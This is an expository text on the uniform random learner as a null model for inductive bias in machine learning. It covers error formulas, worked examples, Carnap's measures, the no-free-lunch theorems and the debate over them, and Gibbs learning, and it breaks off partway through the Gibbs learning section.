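# Random learners as a baseline for inductive bias

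## What the uniform random learner is and how often it errs

In machine learning, a uniform random learner is a procedure that takes a set of labelled examples and returns a function chosen at random, with equal probability, from all the functions that reproduce every label. It is used as a baseline, not as a practical tool. Because it has no preference among the functions that fit, its mistakes on new inputs show how well a learner can do by fitting the examples alone. The comparison is relevant to the old question of why learning from examples works at all, and to the newer question of why large neural networks usually generalise when they could simply memorise their training data.

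In classification, a rule called the target function gives each input, such as a photograph or a string of bits, its right label from a short list of labels, or classes. Each target function defines one task. The learner has no access to the target function. It gets a training set, which is some of the inputs with their right labels, and must produce a function that labels every input. The measure of success is how well the learner's function labels unseen inputs, those outside the training set. A learner interpolates if it makes no errors on the training set, as large neural networks routinely do.

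Two functions can fit every training example and disagree on every other input. A learner still has to return one function, and its inductive bias, a neutral term here, is whatever makes it return that one instead of another that fits. Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote in their 1995 survey of the subject, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. This is broad enough to include a preference for short rules, the assumption behind nearest-neighbour methods that inputs close to each other tend to share a label, and even a rule of taking whichever function comes first in some arbitrary list.

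The uniform random learner has only one requirement, which is to fit the training data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2025) calls it the "unbiased learner" and plots its error next to the errors of trained neural networks. It serves as a null model for inductive bias, meaning that its results show what an observer would see if inductive bias were absent. Comparing a trained network with it is like comparing the rolls of a die that may be loaded with those of a fair die.

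A null model is only as good as its match to the real thing in every other respect. The random learner fits its training set exactly, and so does an interpolating network. If the two differ in their expected error on unseen inputs, the fit can't be the reason, because both have it. The difference has to come from how the network ends up with one fitting function and not another. (For a learner that leaves some training examples wrong, the match is looser, since the two then differ in fit as well.)

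The learner in this section draws from all functions from inputs to labels with equal probability. Other researchers, from around 1990 on, studied learners that draw at random within a restricted class of rules, and many neural-network experiments draw random weights and take whatever function the network then computes. Both procedures favour some functions over others, so the error formulas below do not hold for them.

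### The expected error

Let there be $N$ inputs, $m$ of them in the training set (counting repeats once), and $C$ classes. A function is just a list of $N$ labels, one per input, so there are $C^N$ functions in total. The training set settles $m$ entries of the list. The other $N-m$ entries are free, each with $C$ possible values, which leaves

$$C^{N-m}$$

functions that fit.

Fixing the label of one unseen input $x$ to $c$ leaves $N-m-1$ entries free, so $C^{N-m-1}$ fitting functions give $x$ that label. This is $1/C$ of all fitting functions, whichever label $c$ is. Similarly, the share of fitting functions that give $k$ unseen inputs any $k$ particular labels is $1/C^k$, the product of the separate shares. The random learner's labels for unseen inputs are therefore independent, and each is drawn uniformly from the $C$ classes.

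Equivalently, the learner copies the training labels into a table and fills each blank by rolling a fair $C$-sided die. This is also how one would run it on a computer, since listing all the functions that fit the training data is infeasible for all but the tiniest problems.

The rest is short. Exactly one of the $C$ labels is right at $x$, so the learner is wrong there with probability $1-1/C$. Averaged over the unseen inputs, its expected error is

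$$1-\frac{1}{C},$$

which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten.

The expected error does not depend on the target function, so it is the same for a constant rule, a simple threshold and a patternless list of labels. It also does not depend on how the training inputs were chosen or on their number, $m$. Each further training example divides the number of fitting functions by $C$ but leaves the expected error on the remaining inputs unchanged.

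Most experiments comparing neural networks with this learner use a small test system introduced in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). The inputs are the 128 strings of seven bits and the label is a single bit, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Mingard and colleagues trained on 64 of the strings and tested on the other 64, which leaves $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. They remark that with so many, it is unsurprising if the unbiased learner does no better than chance.

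The random learner errs half the time on unseen strings because of a symmetry, not because so many functions fit the training set. With two classes, every fitting function that is right at an unseen string $x$ has exactly one partner that is wrong at $x$ and agrees with it on all other inputs, and a uniform draw is equally likely to pick either. The error rate is therefore still one half when the training set contains 127 of the 128 strings and only two functions fit, one right and one wrong on the last string. The number of fitting functions does affect how likely the learner is to pick the target itself. Only one fitting function has no errors, so when $2^{64}$ functions fit, that chance is about 1 in $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

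Because of this symmetry, the random learner does not extend even a constant pattern to new inputs. If all 64 training strings have the label 0, it reproduces those 64 zeros but gives the label 1 to about half of the remaining strings. Almost anyone would guess that the 65th string is also labeled 0, but that guess relies on an inductive bias that the random learner lacks, namely the assumption that new strings will be labeled like the old ones.

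People also use "chance" to mean the error of always guessing the most common class, rather than $1-1/C$. If 90% of the unseen inputs in a two-class task belong to class 0, a learner that always answers 0 errs on 10% of them, while the random learner errs on about 50%. A network with 12% error on this task would do much better than the random learner but slightly worse than the constant answer. It would have an inductive bias, but possibly only a preference for the more common label.

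### The spread around the expectation

A single draw will rarely land exactly on the expected value. Write $T$ for the set of unseen inputs on which someone tests the learner and $|T|$ for their number. With two classes the random learner makes an error on each with probability one half, independently, so the number of errors follows the binomial distribution

$$\text{errors} \sim \text{Binomial}\left(|T|, \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

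This is the distribution of heads in $|T|$ tosses of a fair coin. Its mean is $|T|/2$ and its standard deviation $\sqrt{|T|}/2$. Dividing by $|T|$ turns the count into an error rate, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{|T|}}.$$

For the 64 unseen strings of the seven-bit system, the standard deviation of the error rate is 0.0625, or four strings. About 97% of draws produce between 24 and 40 errors. Roughly one draw in 26,000 produces 16 errors or fewer, an error rate of 0.25 or lower.

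For $C$ classes the error probability at each input is $1-1/C$ instead of one half, and the standard deviation of the rate becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1/C)(1-1/C)}{|T|}}.$$

With ten classes and 10,000 unseen inputs, the size of a common image benchmark's test set, the uniform random learner's expected error is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.003, so its error is practically constant. On small test sets, the error varies fairly widely.

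Nobody can list every possible photograph, so Mingard and colleagues define functions only on the inputs in the training set or the test set. Two functions that differ only on a photograph outside both sets count as the same function. The number of functions that fit the training data is then $C^{|T|}$, which for 10,000 test images in ten classes is a 1 followed by 10,000 zeros. This restriction doesn't change the error formulas. The random learner labels each input independently, so the labels on the test set have the same distribution whether or not the function also labels other inputs.

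The mean and spread of the random learner's error do not depend on the target. On a plot of error against target complexity, its expected error is a horizontal line, at 0.5 for two classes, with the same scatter between draws at every complexity. Any slope in a real learner's curve therefore comes from that learner's bias and how well that bias fits the different targets.

### Unseen inputs and the whole domain

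Everything so far concerns only inputs absent from the training data. The share of wrong predictions on these inputs is called off-training-set error. Grossman, Knill and Wolpert (1995) explain in *Off-Training-Set Error for the Gibbs and the Bayes Optimal Generalizers* that people usually test a learner instead on inputs that come from the same process as the training inputs. Some of the test inputs may then also be in the training set, and the learner gets credit for memorising them.

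For the random learner it is easy to work out how much credit. Over the whole domain of $N$ inputs, it makes no errors on the share $m/N$ that it trained on and errs at the rate $1-1/C$ on the rest. With two classes the expected error over the whole domain is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right).$$

If half of the inputs were in training, the expected error over all inputs is 25%. So if a network trained on 64 of the 128 seven-bit strings has an error of 25% when tested on all 128, it has done no better than chance, even though three out of four answers are correct.

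The table gives both measures for the seven-bit system as the training set grows.

| Strings in training | Functions that fit | Expected error on unseen strings | Expected error on all 128 strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 0.5 | 0.109 |
| 127 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

The values in the last column fall steadily towards zero as data come in, as they would in a good learning curve. The entire decline comes from the growing share of inputs that the learner can look up.

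The same thing happens a little more slowly if the training examples are drawn at random with replacement, because some strings repeat. After $m$ uniform draws, the expected share of strings still unseen is $(1-1/N)^m$. After 128 draws from the 128 strings, about 37% are still unseen, and the random learner's expected error over the whole domain is about 18%.

The right measure depends on the purpose. If the same inputs keep coming back in use, a learner should get credit for having memorised them. Grossman and colleagues point out that in much of protein structure prediction for drug design, only new inputs are of interest. The choice hardly matters for photographs, because exact repeats are so rare that the two measures nearly coincide, but it matters a great deal on a domain of 128 strings. A test for inductive bias should leave out memorised answers, because they carry no information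 about how a learner generalises and including them dilutes the comparison.

Unlike ordinary error, expected off-training-set error can rise as the training set grows, even for the Bayes-optimal learner, which makes the best possible guesses given a correct account of which targets are likely. Grossman and colleagues note that this can happen when some inputs are sampled more often than others. The frequently sampled inputs leave the unseen set first, and if the remaining inputs are harder, the average error on the unseen set goes up. They prove that the Bayes-optimal learner's expected off-training-set error cannot rise when all inputs are equally likely to be sampled. The random learner's expected error stays the same under any sampling scheme because it has the same chance of error at every unseen input.

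The flat column in the table is an example of a more general claim. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert proves that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify any correlation between how well a learner reproduces its training set and its error outside that set. He concludes that anyone who fits a function to data and then relies on it is implicitly making an assumption about the physical world. The random learner makes no such assumption, and although it reproduces the training set perfectly, its error elsewhere is the same as that of uniform random guessing.

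### Three bits, worked in full

The case of three-bit inputs is small enough to count by hand. The inputs are the eight strings from 000 to 111 and the label is again one bit, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible target functions. The learner trains on the four strings whose first bit is 0 (000, 001, 010 and 011). The four strings that begin with 1 are unseen.

Four free entries leave $2^4 = 16$ functions that fit. On the four unseen strings, one of these functions is the target and makes no errors, four make one error, six make two, four make three, and one makes four. The random learner draws from the sixteen with equal probability, so it makes two errors on average, and its error rate has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. It makes no errors with probability 1/16. These figures hold for each of the 256 targets individually.

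By contrast, a learner that ignores the first bit has a definite inductive bias. After seeing the label of 010, it gives 110 the same label, and it does the same for the other three pairs. It also fits the training set perfectly. We can test it on two targets, the rule "the label is the second bit" and parity, where the label is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones.

| Unseen string | Second bit: prediction | Second bit: truth | Parity: prediction | Parity: truth |
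|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The learner makes no errors on the first target. On parity it gets all four unseen strings wrong, because it predicts the same label whatever the first bit is, while changing that bit always flips the parity. The random learner's average error rate is one half, so both results are equally far from it. A bias that doesn't suit the target is therefore as visible in the comparison as one that does, but it puts the error rate above one half instead of below.

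A biased learner can also have the same error rate as the random learner's expectation on a particular target. If the target is "the first bit and the second bit are both 1", all four training labels are 0, so the learner predicts 0 throughout. It is right on 100 and 101 and wrong on 110 and 111, which gives an error rate of 0.5. Matching the baseline on one target is therefore weak evidence that a learner has no bias. The random learner has the much stronger property that its expected error rate is 0.5 on every target.

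We now run the first-bit-ignoring learner on all 256 targets. The targets fall into sixteen groups according to their four training labels, and each group contains sixteen targets that differ only on the unseen strings. The learner gets the same training data for every target in a group, so it makes the same four predictions. Of the sixteen targets, one matches all four predictions, four differ from them on one string, six on two, four on three and one on all four. The totals over the sixteen groups are as follows.

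| Errors on the four unseen strings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | 16 | 64 | 96 | 64 | 16 |

These are the random learner's proportions, 1 : 4 : 6 : 4 : 1. The sixteen targets with no errors are precisely the functions that do not depend on the first bit. Each has a counterpart with the same training labels on which the learner gets every unseen string wrong. The counterpart of "the second bit" is "exactly one of the first two bits is 1", and the learner cannot distinguish them because they agree on all strings that begin with 0.

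The number of errors varies for different reasons in the two learners. The random learner's errors vary from draw to draw even when the target is fixed, whereas the biased learner makes the same number of errors on a given target every time and varies only between targets. Their agreement over all 256 targets therefore does not make them interchangeable on any one target. If most targets in the world did not depend on the first bit, the biased learner would nearly always be right, while the random learner would still be guessing at random.

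Any rule for turning four training labels into four predictions, even a seemingly absurd one such as predicting the opposite label each time, would have produced the same totals as the rule that ignores the first bit. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, and Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved general theorems that include this result as a very small case.

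## From Carnap to no free lunch: why a learner without bias cannot learn

### Carnap's two measures

The idea behind Schaffer's and Wolpert's theorems is older than machine learning. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to calculate how strongly evidence supports a prediction, using logic alone. He lists every complete description of a small world, gives each one a weight, and removes those that contradict the evidence. The probability of a prediction is the share of the remaining weight on descriptions in which it comes true. As Carnap (1955) explains in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, a shorter account of the theory, each choice of weights defines an inductive method, because the weights determine the probability of any hypothesis given any evidence.

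In a world of three balls, each black (B) or white (W), there are eight complete descriptions, from BBB to WWW, and the obvious choice is to give each a weight of 1/8. If the first two balls are black, only BBB and BBW are left, with equal weights, so the probability that the third ball is black is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 after two white balls, or before any observations. Even after 99 black balls in a world of 100, two descriptions with equal weights remain, so the last ball still has an even chance of being white.

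Carnap's alternative gives every structure equal weight. A structure records how many balls are black but not which ones, so three balls have four structures. Each structure gets a weight of 1/4, split equally among its descriptions.

| Structure | Descriptions | Weight of each if descriptions are equal | Weight of each if structures are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 black | BBB | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 black, 1 white | BBW, BWB, WBB | 1/8 | 1/12 |
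| 1 black, 2 white | BWW, WBW, WWB | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 3 white | WWW | 1/8 | 1/4 |

After two black balls the same two descriptions remain, but BBB now has three times the weight of BBW, and the probability of a third black ball is 3/4. It was 1/2 at the start and 2/3 after one black ball. In general, if $k$ of the first $n$ balls are black, the next one is black with probability

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

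a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. Carnap's own worked case has four balls, of which the first three are black, white and black. The fourth is black with probability 1/2 if descriptions have equal weights and 3/5 if structures do.

Carnap rejected giving every description equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, quote a passage from his 1950 book in which he equates equal weights with a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". Sterkenburg and Grünwald also found the same point in George Boole's 1854 discussion of balls in a bag that are each equally likely to be black or white.

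The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. It does not settle which of the two measures to use, because both spread weight equally over some set of possibilities. Carnap also shows that an unrestricted version of the principle contradicts itself. Suppose a ball may be blue, red or yellow. Indifference between "blue" and "not blue" gives blue a probability of 1/2. But indifference between "red" and "not red" gives red 1/2, and splitting the rest equally between blue and yellow gives blue only 1/4.

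If the balls are inputs and the colours are labels, a complete description is a function from inputs to labels. Giving every description equal weight and then removing those that don't fit the evidence produces exactly the distribution from which the uniform random learner draws.

By contrast, suppose a learner drew with the structure weights in the seven-bit system. After 64 training strings all labelled 0, it would give each unseen string the label 0 with probability 65/66. This is an inductive bias, but a crude one, because the structure measure depends only on how many strings have each label. If the training labels are 32 zeros and 32 ones, the learner gives each unseen string an equal chance of either label, even when the target copies the second bit.

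### Mitchell's even split

Tom Mitchell's 1980 paper *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, the source of the definition of bias quoted earlier, makes the same argument about learning programs. Mitchell considers a learner that keeps every rule that fits the examples, instead of picking one, and classifies a new input only if the rules agree, or by majority vote. If every function is a permitted rule, the fitting functions pair off as described above, so the vote is a tie on every unseen input, whatever the examples were. The learner can then only look up the examples it has stored.

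Restricting the permitted rules breaks the tie. Suppose the inputs are strings of three bits and the learner considers only three rules: copy the first bit, copy the second or copy the third. One example, 110 with the label 1, rules out the third rule. The two remaining rules both assign 1 to 111 and 0 to 000 and 001, so the learner can now classify these three unseen strings. The two rules assign different labels to the other four.

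The example does not support these three answers. If the true rule is "exactly two bits are 1", the example looks the same, but the unanimous answer for 111 is wrong.

Mitchell's learner takes a vote among the functions that fit the data and gets a tie, while the uniform random learner picks one at random. The argument so far covers only these two learners, but Schaffer and Wolpert proved that no other way of picking a fitting function does better on average across all targets.

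### The conservation law and its proof

Schaffer measured a learner's performance by its accuracy on unseen inputs minus the accuracy of random guessing. His conservation law is that, for any learner, these differences add up to zero over all possible targets. A learner that does better than chance on some targets must therefore do worse than chance on others, by the same total amount.

Wolpert proved a more general result that allows noisy labels and learners that use random numbers. If one averages uniformly over all targets and counts only errors outside the training set, any two learners have the same expected error. His best-known example compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, holds back part of the training data, trains each candidate on the rest and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the part held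 back. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the most errors. By the theorem, the two procedures do equally well on average over all targets.

To prove this for noise-free labels, we again take $N$ inputs and $C$ classes. We fix the training inputs, label them with the target $f$, and pick an unseen input $x$. We then divide the $C^N$ possible targets into groups of $C$ that agree on every input except $x$, where each target in a group gives a different label.

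Since $x$ is outside the training set, all the targets in a bundle produce the same training data. The learner therefore returns the same function for all of them and predicts the same label at $x$. This prediction is right for exactly one target in the bundle and wrong for the other $C-1$. The average error at $x$ is thus $1-1/C$ in every bundle, and so also over all targets:

$$\frac{1}{C^N}\sum_{f}\mathbf{1}\big[A(S_f)(x)\neq f(x)\big]=1-\frac{1}{C}.$$

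Here $A$ is the learner, $S_f$ is the training set with labels from $f$, and the bracketed term is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The equation holds at every unseen input, so it also holds for the average over unseen inputs. It also holds for random training inputs, as long as the draw does not depend on the target. If the learner uses random numbers, we fix those numbers, apply the argument and average over them.

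Each condition matters. If $x$ were in the training set, the targets in a bundle would produce different training data, and the learner could get the right answer from the data. If the targets in a bundle had unequal weights, a learner could gain by favoring the target with the most weight. The scoring rule also matters. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and the score is the squared difference between prediction and label. A learner that always predicts 1/2 then has an error of 1/4 on every target, while one that predicts only 0 or 1 has an average error of 1/2. So some learners do better than others on average under this score. Wolpert (1996) discusses such differences in a companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*.

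The result also holds when a learner predicts one outcome at a time and sees each outcome before making the next prediction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with someone who predicts on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 prediction rules, since a rule must give a prediction for each of the seven records that could precede one. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. Rules that predict tomorrow will be like today do no better in this count than rules that predict the opposite.

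### What a learner can gain on the baseline

The uniform random learner has an expected error of $1-1/C$ on every single target. Any other learner has the same error on average over targets. The amounts by which a learner beats the baseline therefore add up to zero:

$$\sum_f\left[\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)-\mathrm{err}_A(f)\right]=0,$$

where $\mathrm{err}_A(f)$ is the learner's expected off-training-set error when the target is $f$. If it does better than the random learner on some targets, it must do worse on others, and the total loss equals the total gain.

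With two classes and fixed training inputs, each target can be paired with another so that a deterministic learner's errors on unseen inputs average exactly 50% across the two. Suppose the learner has an error of 10% on one target. The other target has the same labels on the training inputs and the opposite labels on all unseen inputs. The learner gets the same training data and makes the same predictions, so its error on this target is 90%.

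With more than two classes, a learner can beat the random learner by more than it can lose to it. With ten classes, for example, the random learner errs on 90% of unseen inputs, so another learner can do better by up to 90 percentage points but worse by at most 10. A perfect result on one target must therefore be offset by losses on at least nine others, and these losses can be small and spread over many more targets.

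Anyone who claims that a bias is useful must therefore say which tasks it is useful for. "This network generalises well" is true or false only relative to a set of targets or a distribution over them. *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance* applies this to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler rules, and concludes that the razor can be valuable only on a subset of all possible learning tasks. Real-world tasks may be such a subset, but that is a claim about the world, and the proof above is not evidence for or against it.

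### Whether the uniform average matters

The average in the theorem counts every target once, including the overwhelming majority that look like lists of coin tosses. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) objected to this in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* They accept that Schaffer's law is true but hold that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Instead they propose to weight each target by the probability $P(f)$ that it occurs:

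$$\sum_f P(f)\left[\mathrm{acc}_A(f)-\frac{1}{2}\right],$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_A(f)$ is the learner's accuracy on unseen inputs in a two-class task. This sum need not be zero. Take the learner from the three-bit example that ignores the first bit. Suppose the target is one of the sixteen functions that don't depend on that bit nine times out of ten, and otherwise any of the other 240 with equal probability. The learner's expected error is then about 5%. The random learner's is still 50%.

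Rao and colleagues also found that performance is conserved under some non-uniform distributions that have certain symmetries. Suppose, for example, that the number of black balls among the three is always even, so that only BBW, BWB, WBB and WWW can occur, with equal probability. A learner given one ball as a training example can't predict the colour of either remaining ball better than by guessing, but a learner given two can work out the third for certain.

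Sterkenburg and Grünwald report an argument by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz that the uniform distribution is not neutral, even though it favours no target. Under the uniform distribution over infinite sequences of black and white, with probability 1 the sequence has half of each colour in the long run and no computer program can generate it. Anyone who adopts this distribution is therefore certain in advance that the world has no pattern that a program could find.

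*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi et al., 2023) adds measurements to the objection. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. The fraction of $n$-bit strings with complexity $n-k$ or less is at most $2^{1-k}$, so fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Labels drawn uniformly at random can therefore almost never be compressed that much.

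Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real labels can be compressed by using trained networks as compressors. A network assigns a probability to each possible label of an image, and a standard coding method can then store the right label in few bits if its probability is high. They added the length of these codes to the number of bits needed to describe the network itself, and compared the total with plain storage, which takes about 3.3 bits per label for ten classes. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, greatly compressed the labels of the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Simpler networks did the same on most of the tabular datasets tested. These results rule out, with extremely high confidence, that these labels were drawn uniformly at random.

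They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If the labels of $n$ inputs are uniformly random, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier $p$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{CE}(p)\ \geq\ \ln C-\frac{\ln 2}{n}\Big(K(p)+2\log_2 K(p)+\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}+c\Big).$$

$\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the classifier predicts the labels, and $\ln C$ is its value for uniform guessing. $K(p)$ is the complexity of the classifier and $c$ is a small constant. A classifier much smaller than the data can hardly do better than guessing uniformly.

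This is a different kind of result from Wolpert's because it concerns error on the data set itself, not on inputs outside it. A lookup table of all the labels needs about $n\log_2 C$ bits. With that value for $K(p)$, the right-hand side falls to zero or below, and the bound no longer excludes a perfect fit. So the theorem places no real limit on a learner that memorises, such as the uniform random learner.

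Goldblum and colleagues argue that real tasks are not only non-random but share enough structure across very different fields for a single simplicity bias to serve most of them. As evidence, they rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to convolutional networks. Although these tables have no spatial structure, the researchers derived guarantees that accounted for most of the networks' performance. They therefore reject the common inference from the no-free-lunch theorems that every problem needs its own specially designed learner. They claim that the bias helps on tasks with compressible labels and that such tasks are very common, which is compatible with the theorems.

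### Wolpert's answer

Wolpert (2020) replied to objections of this kind in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* He writes that the uniform average over problems is a mathematical tool for comparing learners without assuming anything about which problems occur, not an endorsement of a uniform distribution.

He adds that it isn't enough to show that the real distribution is non-uniform, because some non-uniform distributions favour a given learner and others favour its rival. He proves this for search algorithms, which look for the best value of an unknown function. Any two of them again perform equally well when averaged over all distributions $P(f)$. He says an earlier attempt to refute the theorems with Kolmogorov complexity just assumed a distribution that favours short programs, which is consistent with the theorems.

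His positive account is a formula for how well a learner does once it has seen a training set $d$. In terms of expected error it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}\mid d]=\sum_{h}\sum_{f}P(h\mid d)\,P(f\mid d)\,M_d(h,f).$$

Given the data $d$, $P(h\mid d)$ is the probability that the learner returns the function $h$, and $P(f\mid d)$ is the probability that the target is $f$. $M_d(h,f)$ is the share of unseen inputs on which $h$ and $f$ differ. The error is low when the functions the learner is likely to return agree with the likely targets on unseen inputs, which Wolpert calls alignment.

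The random learner is related to the theorem through the symmetry of $M_d$ in the formula, which means that exchanging the learner and the world does not change the error. The uniform random learner spreads $P(h\mid d)$ equally over all fitting functions, and its expected error is $1-1/C$ in any world. By the same symmetry, every learner has that expected error in a uniform world, which spreads $P(f\mid d)$ equally over the same functions. The first result does not assume a uniform world, so evidence that real tasks are not uniformly distributed does not weaken the uniform random learner as a null model.

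The measurements by Goldblum and colleagues bear on $P(f\mid d)$ but don't determine it. They show that the labels collected so far did not come from a uniform draw. The measurements would have been the same in a world where all labels collected up to today are compressible and all later ones are random. Few people would take that world seriously, but the reason for dismissing it is itself inductive. Wolpert makes the same point about cross-validation. He admits that it is hard to construct targets on which anti-cross-validation wins, or to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. Yet nobody has written down the assumption about the world that justifies preferring cross-validation.

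Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. In 1992 Wolpert argued only that a uniform world cannot be excluded a priori. By 1996 he was calling uniform distributions "the average case" and asking users of a learning algorithm to show that the true distribution favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that an average over all distributions needs a weighting, just as an average over targets does, and that Wolpert has not justified his. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective probability distribution over learning situations.

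Even if their doubts are justified, a weaker theorem that needs no average still rules out a learner that is good at everything. For every procedure that turns data into predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another procedure does well. They trace one version to a 1963 proof by Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts the next colour in a sequence, we can build a sequence in which each colour is the opposite of the program's prediction. That program is always wrong, but another program can generate the sequence and so predict it perfectly.

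The textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David covers two-class tasks in which the training set contains at most half of the possible inputs. For every learner, there is a task on which its expected error over all inputs is at least about 1/4, although another learner makes no errors on that task. A uniform random learner trained on half of the inputs also has an expected error of about 1/4 over all inputs.

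### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we can have reason to prefer one learner to another even if no learner is good everywhere. The no-free-lunch theorems are about procedures that take only data, whereas many standard methods also take a model, which the user chooses for the problem at hand. We can fairly judge such a method by how well it does with the model it was given.

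Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which takes a class of rules $\mathcal{F}$ and returns the one with the fewest errors on the training set. If $\mathcal{F}$ is finite and the $n$ training examples are independent draws from the same source as later inputs, the expected error of the returned rule exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{2n}},$$

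where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of rules. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.06. The guarantee holds for every target. The opposite method, which returns the rule with the most training errors, comes equally close to the worst rule in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it "an aberration" to say that the two methods are equally justified. They give a similar argument for cross-validation, whose expected error approaches that of the best candidate as the data grow, while anti-cross-validation approaches the worst.

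This guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's theorem because it only ensures a result close to the best in the class, and on most targets even the best rule is little better than guessing. Suppose there are a million inputs with two classes and the target is drawn uniformly at random. Each of the 1,000 rules then errs on almost exactly half of the inputs, from about 49.8% for the best to about 50.2% for the worst. Minimising and maximising training errors therefore give practically the same result, as the theorem requires. The results differ substantially only on targets for which the class contains a rule that is much better than guessing.

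Wolpert also objects that such guarantees hold the target fixed and average over training sets, when in practice the training set is known and the target is not. He insists that, however large the domain, one cannot convert them into statements about off-training-set error without an assumption about $P(f)$. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that off-training-set error is nearly the same in practice as the error the guarantees cover. They are right that the two are close on a large domain, but this gives the user no reason to expect that the class contains a good rule.

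That reason has to come from knowledge of the problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. A doctor and an astronomer can each defend a model without first establishing that nature in general is regular. This makes the demand for justification more manageable but doesn't end it, because each local assumption rests on earlier inferences of the same kind. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) takes the same position, that justification can be given relative to a model but no model can be justified absolutely.

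The uniform random learner is a limiting case of this scheme. It performs empirical risk minimisation over the class of all functions, choosing at random among the many that make zero training errors. In the seven-bit system with 64 training strings, the class has $2^{128}$ members and the bound is 0.83, which is useless because guessing already achieves 0.5. The bound is this weak because a class that excludes no functions carries no assumption about the target.

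Large neural networks are a difficult case for the model-relative defence. They can fit almost any set of labels, so the class of functions they can compute excludes very little, yet they often generalise well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the separation between method and model is much more contentious in deep learning. If such a network beats the random learner, the restriction to its class cannot fully explain why, and much of the bias must come from training's tendency to select some fitting functions over others.

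## Random choice within a restricted class: Gibbs learning from around 1990

A learner that chooses uniformly at random among the rules that fit its training data can still generalise if it chooses within a restricted class. In the earlier example with three rules for three-bit strings, the training example 110 with the label 1 left two rules, "copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit". If the target is "copy the first bit", a learner that picks between them at random returns the target half the time. Otherwise it copies the second bit and errs on four of the seven unseen strings. Its expected error is therefore 2/7, or about 0.29, compared with 0.5 for the uniform random learner. Both learners choose uniformly among the rules that fit, so the bias lies in considering only three of the 256 functions, and it helps here because the target is one of the three.

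Around 1990, physicists and computer scientists began to study large versions of this learner, which they called the Gibbs learner. It has a class of rules and a prior, which assigns each rule a fixed probability. It discards every rule that gets a training example wrong, then draws one of the remaining rules with probability proportional to its prior. If the class is finite and the prior is uniform, all remaining rules are equally likely. The uniform random learner is the special case in which the class contains every function.

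### How examples thin out a class

Let $\varepsilon$ be the error of a rule, here the probability that it mislabels an input from the same source as the training inputs. The rule gets one random example right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and $m$ independent examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, build their whole theory on this observation. If $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is the share of rules in the class with error $\varepsilon$, the share of the class that has error $\varepsilon$ and survives $m$ examples is on average

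$$\rho(\varepsilon)\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Bad rules drop out faster than good ones. In an invented example, a class of 10,000 rules contains the target, 99 rules with an error of 0.05, 900 with an error of 0.2 and 9,000 that do no better than chance.

| Error of the rule | Rules at the start | Expected survivors, 10 examples | Expected survivors, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
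| 0.05 | 99 | 59.3 | 7.6 |
| 0.2 | 900 | 96.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 8.8 | practically 0 |
| Mean error of the survivors | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

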